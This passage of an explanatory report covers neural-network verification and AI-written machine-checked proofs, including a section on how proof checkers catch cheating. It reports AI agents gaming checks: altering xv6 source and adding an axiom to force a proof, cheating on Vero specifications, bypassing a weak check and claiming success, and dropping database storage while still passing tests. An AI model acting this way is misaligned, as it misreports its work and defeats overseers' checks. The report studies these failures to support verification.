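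Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write rules about them. One rule is that the network must never advise "clear" when the intruder is close and directly ahead. If B is the set of inputs that describe such situations and s is a score, the rule is

x ∈ B ⟹ s_clear(x) > min(s_weak left(x), s_weak right(x), s_strong left(x), s_strong right(x))

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so a network could still give wrong advice between tested points.

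### How to prove something about a network

The networks are built from additions, multiplications by fixed numbers, and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A toy network with two inputs shows how a proof works:

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b), with a and b between 0 and 1

Suppose y must never be negative. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value of each part. The sum a + b lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU does too. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second from the first puts y between −1 and 2, which does not prove that y is never negative.

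These bounds are too wide because they are computed as if the two ReLUs were unrelated. For y to be −1, the first ReLU would have to output 0, which requires a = 0, and the second would have to output 1, which requires a = 1.

Bound propagation keeps some of the connection by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. With q = a − b, the line (q + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(q) for q between −1 and 1. The first ReLU changes nothing, because a + b is never negative. Therefore

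y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 1)/2 = a/2 + 3b/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

This is better than −1 but still not enough. The remaining step is to split on the second ReLU:

- If a − b is negative or zero, the second ReLU is 0 and y = a + b, which is at least 0.
- If a − b is positive, the second ReLU changes nothing and y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is also at least 0.

One of the two cases always applies, so y is never negative. Branch-and-bound automates this procedure. It calculates bounds for each case, splits a case in two if its bounds are too loose, and repeats until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the rule.

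A solver-based search instead looks for values of a and b that make y negative. If it proves that none exist, the rule holds. If the rule were "y is at least 0.5", the search could return a = b = 0 as a counterexample.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting on all of them would give 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Practical tools depend on avoiding most of the splits, as the toy example did for the first ReLU.

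### ACAS Xu in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, is a solver-based search. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, which may be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

Reluplex was a large advance at the time. With a four-hour limit, it solved all eight simple test problems. The best of the five other solvers solved three, and two widely used general solvers solved none. Checking harder rules still took Reluplex hours.

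By 2026, checking the same rules took seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 such tools, called verifiers. The table compares Reluplex with one of them, the French tool PyRAT. The 2017 times are averages, and the 2026 runs used different hardware, including a graphics processor.

| Rule | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
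|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 41 of 45 networks proved, 2.7 hours each; 4 timed out | 45 of 45 proved, 1–3 seconds each |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear" never has the worst score | 35 of 36 refuted, 39 minutes each | 39 of 45 refuted, up to 6 seconds each |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear" (two versions) | 84 of 84 checks proved, 5–11 minutes each | 84 of 90 proved, 1–3 seconds each |
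| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out | Refuted in 2 seconds |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | Refuted in 11 hours | Refuted in 1 second |

The competition included 186 checks on ACAS Xu. PyRAT and two other verifiers completed them all, proving 139 and refuting 47.

A refuted rule can mean that the rule is wrong rather than the network. Katz and colleagues decided in one such case that "clear" could acceptably have the worst score, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the last rule in the table showed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining. Engineers would then have to repeat the proofs for the new network, but at PyRAT's speed all 186 checks take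 about five minutes.

### How far verifiers scale

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and completed 94% of them. Its results on some of the benchmarks show what verifiers can and cannot handle:

| Network | Inputs | Adjustable numbers in the network | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
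|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformer | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifier for 100 kinds of object | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifier | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

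The difficulty depends on more than network size. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the verifier proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. The small vision transformer, which uses more complicated functions than ReLU, has less than a thousandth as many parameters, but the verifier left 77 of its checks unfinished.

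The runner-up, Vibecheck, completed 3,108 checks, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier that reports a false proof hides a defect, so it is as dangerous as a faulty tool for checking railway data. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. These answers include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples, and the totals range from 1 for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, a new tool. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

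False proofs are hard to detect because for most checks nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One verifier, ACT, received full marks for proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. These extra proofs may be correct, but the competition cannot confirm this. The benchmark's designers warn in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most cases with counterexamples.

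Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound, yet it received credit for 115 of the ACAS Xu properties.

To test for false proofs directly, the competition includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN came from this benchmark.

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step, so a deployed network may behave differently from the one in the proof. Katz and colleagues measured and limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but could not guarantee that its answers were correct. The 2026 organisers give full marks for a counterexample that misses the required output by at most 0.0001, but do not use it to overturn another tool's proof. This probably explains the results for an adaptive cruise control network, where at least one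 property was both proved and refuted but no tool lost points. The winner proved 34 of the 50 properties and refuted the other 16, while two other tools refuted 17.

A better solution would be for each verifier to produce a proof that a small, independent program could check. An assessor would then need to trust only that program, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call such proof checking a longer-term goal for the competition.

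### From single advisories to whole encounters

All the ACAS Xu rules above concern one decision at a time. They do not imply that the aircraft stay apart.

Suppose two aircraft are 4 kilometres apart and approach head-on at 200 metres per second each, so they will meet in ten seconds. A network that alternates every second between "strong left" and "strong right" satisfies the rule against advising "clear". But its aircraft moves only about 50 metres sideways in that time, while a steady strong turn would move it about 510 metres.

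To prove that aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the network's next input:

xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, N(xₖ), wₖ)

Here xₖ is the situation at step k, N(xₖ) is the network's advice, wₖ is what the intruder does, and F describes how both aircraft move. The property is that the two aircraft stay more than a set distance apart at every step.

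One method starts with a set of possible situations and, at each step, calculates a set that contains every situation that could follow. Exact sets are too complicated to calculate, so the calculated sets have to be slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If each step makes the set 5% wider than it should be, after 60 steps it is nearly 19 times too wide and may include collisions that cannot happen.

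Katz and colleagues left this problem open but suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of when the advice in a lookup table prevents collisions. Bak and Tran later analysed the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). Even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which following the networks' advice leads to a collision. The finding applies to the early prototype networks, which researchers have used as a benchmark ever since.

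With an invariant, engineers can prove safety without following the encounter step by step. They can train a second network to mark out a safe set, then use a verifier to show that no single step leads out of it. This is the same induction used for the toy interlocking. The 2026 competition included 12 checks of this kind, for control tasks with two to six variables. The best tools proved six and refuted the other six.

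A related benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated drone with six variables. Two verifiers completed all 80 checks, proving 68 and refuting 12, and no other tool proved any. However, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proofs apply to a real drone only if somebody also bounds the error of that approximation.

### Why the method stalls on cameras

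ACAS Xu receives the distance to the intruder as a number, whereas a camera produces thousands of colour values. Nobody can define a set like B for pictures that contain a runway or a person, so there is no such set to give the verifier.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, the single-picture guarantee that the Alstom team described. Here it means that the answer stays the same if no colour value changes by more than a limit ε. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 lets each value change by one step. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and the number of pictures within one step of it has 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of these pictures, which are far too many to test.

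If the camera shifts by one pixel, a dark sleeper may appear where there was pale ballast, changing some colour values by a hundred steps or more. The two pictures look almost identical to a person, but the second is far outside the range of the proof. So are pictures with fog, a different coat or a second person.

In one competition benchmark, verifiers try to prove that a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Four verifiers proved this for 93 of 100 cases, but a camera on a train travelling at 20 metres per second moves that far in half a millionth of a second.

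Wider ranges are possible, but accuracy falls. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained specifically to be provable, on small pictures of ten kinds of object. One classifier labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of test pictures, a verifier proved that the label is correct and stays correct when every colour value changes by up to two steps. For a version trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. A railway could not use a detector that is wrong on about four pictures out of ten, however robust its correct answers are.

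Another approach is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the images a camera might capture. In one benchmark, this network receives the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that describe the surroundings. The network under test then estimates the distance from the generated image. Together, the two networks have only five inputs, and engineers can state in metres how close the estimate must be to the original distance. The best verifiers proved that the estimate was close enough in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12.

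This gives the proof a meaningful specification, but the guarantee covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce. If that network never draws a wet runway, the proof does not cover rainy conditions. Somebody would have to show that the drawn pictures represent the real ones well enough, which is the problem with synthetic data that safe.trAIn could not solve.

### What aviation regulators accept

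Aviation rules for learned components are still in development. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, started with guidance. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and planned a third as part of work running until 2027.

EASA published the first proposal in its formal rulemaking, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These specifications form a general framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

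A joint committee of two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing the industry's own standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee began work in 2019 and released a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides from the same month, gives June 2026 as the target publication date.

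The draft is a "process standard", according to its full title. Like EN 50716 on the railway, it governs how people develop a system. A proof about a network could serve as evidence in that process but would not replace the rest of it.

Both efforts start with uses in which a person stays involved. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the first proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The proposal also encourages what EASA calls "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". Controllers that learn by trial and error come later in the industry's plans. EUROCAE lists a separate study of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

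The "No Entry" sign detector that Pai analyses shows why assistance is easier to approve. The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, and the detector only adds a warning. Its failure therefore counts as "minor", and aviation rules allow a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. That is 100,000 times the highest failure rate allowed under SIL 4, and about 3,000 failure-free hours of representative flights would be enough to demonstrate that the detector meets it. The system could also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

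ACAS Xu's networks are among the easiest to analyse, but the system is harder to approve because an unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for the intruder if the advice is wrong. A sign detector that warns a pilot could gain approval sooner, even though nobody can specify exactly which pictures contain a sign.

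## Software written and proved by AI

Most ordinary programs are easier to specify than a neural network that processes camera images. A compression program, for example, must be able to restore every file it compresses to its original form. The kind of proof used for Line 14 could therefore cover almost any program with a specification, but for decades it was too expensive for most of them. AI is now reducing the cost by writing the proofs, and often the programs as well.

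### From person-years to weeks

Two handwritten proofs from the 2000s are the usual reference points. One is for CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

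seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, with 200,000 lines of proof that took 20 person-years. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, add that building the kernel took only about two person-years, so the proof cost ten times as much as the program.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports a proof, written largely by Claude, of the small teaching operating system xv6.

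| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2005) | About an eighth as long as the proof | 42,000 lines in all | 3 person-years |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | Two researchers with AI agents, 102 days |

The two researchers spent less than one person-year, even if both worked on all 102 days. Per line of code, the xv6 proof is about ten times as long as seL4's, but the length hardly matters because a computer checks the proof and nobody has to read it. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

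Part of the credit belongs to Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who designed the overall plan and whose prompts were about three times as long as their paper. They also started from an existing formal description of the RISC-V processor. Their theorem covers what the system may output, but not whether it keeps making progress or whether one program can spy on another.

A larger project proved less about each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal-methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. Developers already test these libraries by fuzzing, in which a short program called a fuzz harness passes random data to the library until something crashes. The team turned each harness into a theorem that the compiled program never crashes. Claude then wrote the proof, first repairing the library if it found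 a bug.

The project covered 239 harnesses in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Each theorem applies to every input under 64 MB. Lim and colleagues report that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing would probably miss because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic published their specifications for others to try.

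### Scores when people supply the specification, and when they don't

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reports how often models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proving to an automatic solver, which may explain part of their higher success rates, although the tasks also differed.

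By August 2026 the tasks had grown from single functions to whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total, covering areas such as cryptographic protocols and distributed systems. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the program and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, and most of those it missed depended on invariants shared across a project. Finding such invariants was also a large part of the work for interlockings. Newer models from both companies would probably score higher.

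Scores are much lower when the model has to write the specification too. On VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 completed only 5.5% of the tasks end to end. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report 7.8% for their own system, which uses Claude Opus 4.7. VeriContest and Vero differ in language, problems and working time, so the gap between 87.3% and 5.5% doesn't measure the difficulty of specification alone. It does suggest that a high score on given specifications is weak evidence that a model can do the whole job.

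### How an untrusted model can produce trusted software

Language models make mistakes and sometimes cheat, so it may seem odd to rely on their proofs. The method works because a separate program does the checking:

1. People write the specification and lock it so that the model cannot change it.
2. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A proof checker goes through the proof and tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic.
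4. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.
5. If every step passes, the program meets the specification, no matter who or what wrote it.

A program that returns x + x might have the specification that its result is always even. The result is even if some whole number k satisfies x + x = 2k. A model might propose k = x + 1. The checker works out that 2(x + 1) is not x + x and rejects the proof. The model then proposes k = x, and the checker accepts. The checker only simplifies both sides of the equation and compares them, so it doesn't need to be able to find k itself.

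With p for the program, S for the specification and π for the proof, the condition is

check(p, S, π) = accept ⟹ p ⊨ S, for every π

The condition resembles the one for a checker placed after a neural network, but it is easier to satisfy. A proof checker has the complete program and specification, while a train's checker never has complete information about the situation on the track. Rejection is also harmless because the program stays out of service. Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense in a proof.

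The lock in the first step is essential. While verifying xv6, an agent got stuck on one function because of a real bug elsewhere in xv6, and it changed the xv6 source code to make the proof work. On another attempt it added an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers caught the first change because the agent had no permission to alter the official code, and the second because they automatically listed every axiom that the final theorem used.

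Ye and colleagues copy only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh version of the project and reject unapproved axioms. They rejected GPT-5.5's work for cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to prove in Vero. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a paper about AI-written security software, also describes an agent that bypassed a weak check and reported success.

### What must still be trusted

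A checked proof leaves several other things that could be wrong:

- **The proof checker.** In *Lean*, de Moura, who created the language, tells users that they need to trust only its small core, the kernel. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a false proof through. Lean has several independent kernels, so a second one can recheck an important proof.
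- **The solver.** Verus normally relies on z3, a large automatic solver. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the certificates that solvers produce. For the programs tested, this removed the need to trust z3.
- **The compiler.** A proof about source code is worth little if the compiler mistranslates it. The proofs of xv6 and the 123 libraries avoid this by covering the machine code itself. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for a Linux program on x86, the most common type of server processor.
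- **Supporting software.** The author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* fuzzed a verified compression program and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that every Lean program needs in order to run.
- **The model of the machine.** Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official description of the RISC-V processor while using it. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a single-threaded program, and a real processor can also contain faults that no description mentions.
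- **The specification.** The checker cannot tell whether it describes what people want.

Engineers can reduce their reliance on the first five with better tools or a second check. The specification is different because every tool checks against it.

### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose somebody wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output is in ascending order:

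i < j ⟹ out[i] ≤ out[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A model could prove this in a line or two. The table shows what must be added to the specification before it rules out every wrong answer for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Specification | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| In ascending order | [ ] |
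| Also the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also made up of the same values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In ascending order, with every value as often as in the input | None |

Even the last version permits a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. For 20 numbers, that could mean more than two billion billion attempts. The agents in Vero did something similar but less extreme five times, replacing an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct.

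Some serious projects also leave requirements out of their specifications. The xv6 theorem would hold for a system that never printed anything, much as an interlocking can satisfy its invariant by keeping every signal red. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond. Tests have the same weakness. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed the tests.

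A specification that requires too much is easier to notice than one that requires too little, because the proof fails. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that allows zero as a value. The statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will pass the checker. Like a specification that requires too little, one with an impossible assumption lets faulty programs pass. For example, every program satisfies "If the list is longer than itself, the output is correct."

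Lim and colleagues construct an example in which a fuzz harness is correctly proved never to crash, even though the library it tests is faulty. The library reads a file in pieces, but it limits each piece to the length of the whole file instead of the length that remains. If a user reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so it never triggers the fault.

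### How often specifications are wrong

The measured rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code for simple programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the results on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes. Only 1.9% had one that referred to a separate specification. The method's example prompt also lacked a postcondition, so these figures mainly show that a program can pass the verifier without a proof that it does what was intended, and they are weaker evidence of how badly models write specifications.

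Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed tests withheld from the system. The proofs were valid, so most of these failures probably come from specifications that were too weak or wrong.

A model writes worse specifications when it is also given a faulty program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines models that receive both a requirement and an incorrect program. Only about a quarter of the programs got a valid specification that matched the requirement. When a specification wrongly accepted the faulty program, it was more often because the program had misled the model than because the specification was too weak. With the small model GPT-5.4-mini, 38 cases were due to the program misleading the model and 25 to a weak specification. At La Milesse,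 a subcontractor similarly checked the data against the file that already contained the error.

The most encouraging result is in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), where models that had tests to work against wrote specifications logically equivalent to those of experts for 106 of 110 programs.

### Testing a specification

That experiment uses positive tests, which give a correct answer that the specification must allow, and negative tests, which give a wrong answer that it must exclude. For the sorting program, [1, 3, 3] would be a positive test and the empty list a negative one. The first three specifications in the table would each fail a suitable negative test. But someone has to think of the wrong answer, and a person who forgot about repeated values when writing the specification may forget them again when writing the tests.

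Other methods detect different faults. Vempaty and colleagues check automatically whether the postcondition mentions the separate specification. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second, but a specification that is always true would pass. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that people had missed, but the method cannot detect a specification that is too weak.

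For libraries, Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with one that can make any permitted sequence of calls. An AI agent works out the rules from the code and documentation, such as "open a file before reading it", and the harness tries every order that obeys them. A proof would cover every user who follows the rules, and would fail on the library that reads past the end. Proofs about arbitrarily long sequences are much harder, so the team has published harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges.

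People also need to read the specification, which can be long. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

### Will verified software become normal?

Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, because proofs are becoming easier to produce and the growing amount of AI-written code makes them more necessary. He would rather have a proof of that code than review it by hand. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifying and modelling the system. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the evidence on faulty specifications supports their claim.

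The two positions overlap, because Kleppmann also expects specification to become the main challenge, but he thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Whether he is right depends on the program, especially on whether a usable specification already exists.

Some software has a ready-made specification. "Never crashes" means the same for every library, and a compression program has to return the original data after decompression. A translated program can use the old version as its specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI models translated 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook on their own, each with a proof that the translation was faithful. A tool generated the specifications. Theorem estimates that people would have needed almost three years for the whole job.

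Business software is at the other extreme. Its rules are often undocumented, and breaking one does not cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that automated tools rarely detect such errors because the rules are implicit. Proofs that are easy to produce will not help an insurer whose staff disagree about what the claims system should do. Verification therefore seems likely to become normal for widely shared components with clear tasks well before it does for the applications built on them.

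### Railway habits worth copying

Rule libraries should transfer well from signalling to other software. SafeCap applies the same set of about 50 invariants to every British interlocking it checks, so signalling engineers can review each invariant thoroughly. Software developers could likewise share specifications for common file formats, encryption methods and data structures. Sharing will save less work on a program with unusual requirements.

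Independent review matters even more when AI writes the code, but it should focus on the specification. The reviewer should first check the specification against the original requirement without seeing the program, because a faulty program can mislead a person as well as a model. ValidAItion already has people compare each drafted rule with its source. Few open-source projects have the staff for this, and no assessor requires it of them.

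The "book of assumptions" from the New York metro would also be useful here. A verified library could come with a plain-English list of what its proof assumes about the processor, the operating system, the maximum input size and the order of calls. Enforcing these conditions is harder than on a metro, because the author of a free library does not control who uses it or how.

### Verified components that are ready to use

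Some verified components are already in service. According to Lean (2026), Amazon uses SampCert in a service that lets companies analyse shared data while protecting individuals' privacy. SampCert generates the random noise that hides each person's contribution, and more than 12,000 lines of proof show that the noise has the right distribution. For one common type of noise, SampCert is more than twice as fast as a widely used unverified alternative. Microsoft is rewriting its main encryption library in Rust, and engineers are verifying the new code in the form the developers wrote it.

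Checkers for other tools are also good candidates for AI to write and prove, since they are small and have a precisely defined task. One of the checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* is as fast as the best unverified equivalent. Railways could use such checkers to recheck the results of the solvers behind their proofs, which would give an assessor less software to examine.

The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to versions compiled for RISC-V. Most servers use other processors, so for now users benefit mainly from the bug fixes. xv6 is a teaching system that few people would run for anything important. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and only where somebody has a concrete plan to adopt the verified version.

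## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its trial domains

Proofs about compression libraries and operating systems cover what a program does inside a computer. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that run power grids, design medicines or drive cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit plan for obtaining them. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release.

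### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world outside. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model, ideally a proof that a separate program can check. This is the formula S ∥ E ⊨ P from the level crossing example, with the world model as E and the specification as P, but S may now be an AI system that nobody understands, and E may include people.

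The world model must include everything relevant that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. For example, a model that predicts an electrical transformer's temperature will be between 20 and 50 degrees is sound if the real temperature always stays in that range. The model can represent people by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check every one.

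Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against known science | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
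| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI assembles and people audit | The same search, also using the AI's internal states |
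| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every case |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

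They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees.

The toy interlocking's specification is at level 3 because an engineer wrote a few limited rules by hand. Its verifier is at level 10 because its proof fits in a table that a person can read. Line 14's proof is at level 9 because it has 27,800 proof obligations, too many for a person to read.

The interlocking's world model is harder to place because its level depends on the property being verified. The level drops as the property gets closer to what passengers care about. "The program never commands both signals to turn green" refers only to the program's own variables, so it holds whatever the trains and points do. It needs no world model and reaches level 5. "No two trains collide" needs a model of brakes, drivers and track circuits. Experts can audit such a model, but nobody has derived all of it from physics,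 so it is at level 3.

Errors in the world model also limit the whole guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system that is proved safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this gives 99.64% for an hour. The proof therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.0036 per hour, while SIL 4 requires less than 10⁻⁸. Proving that rate would require a model that errs at most once in 360 billion steps. The true failure rate may be far lower than the proven bound, since many modelling errors are harmless, but the proof cannot establish this.

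### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, set out to build such a system in a £59 million programme. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of the 2024 paper. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, calls the design a "gatekeeper". For a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. AI models help engineers to write a mathematical model of the grid and its safety limits. People audit both.
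2. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a grid controller that is easier to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller will break the limits with no more than a stated probability.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, accepts or rejects the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues add a monitor that compares the real grid with the model, and a backup controller that takes over if the two diverge. The proof could also cover a limited period, such as the next day. If the AI did not produce a new proof in time, the grid would switch to a safe mode.

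The programme aimed to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain. The AI had to surpass existing operations in performance and robustness, and full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple suggested balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and allocating channels in mobile networks.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

ARIA began with mathematical theory, and the project list in its *Safeguarded AI* contains 22 theory projects, many on ways to combine different kinds of mathematical model. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) announced another £14.2 million for software and user interfaces. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

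The largest planned award was £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. ARIA cancelled it in 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected every applicant.

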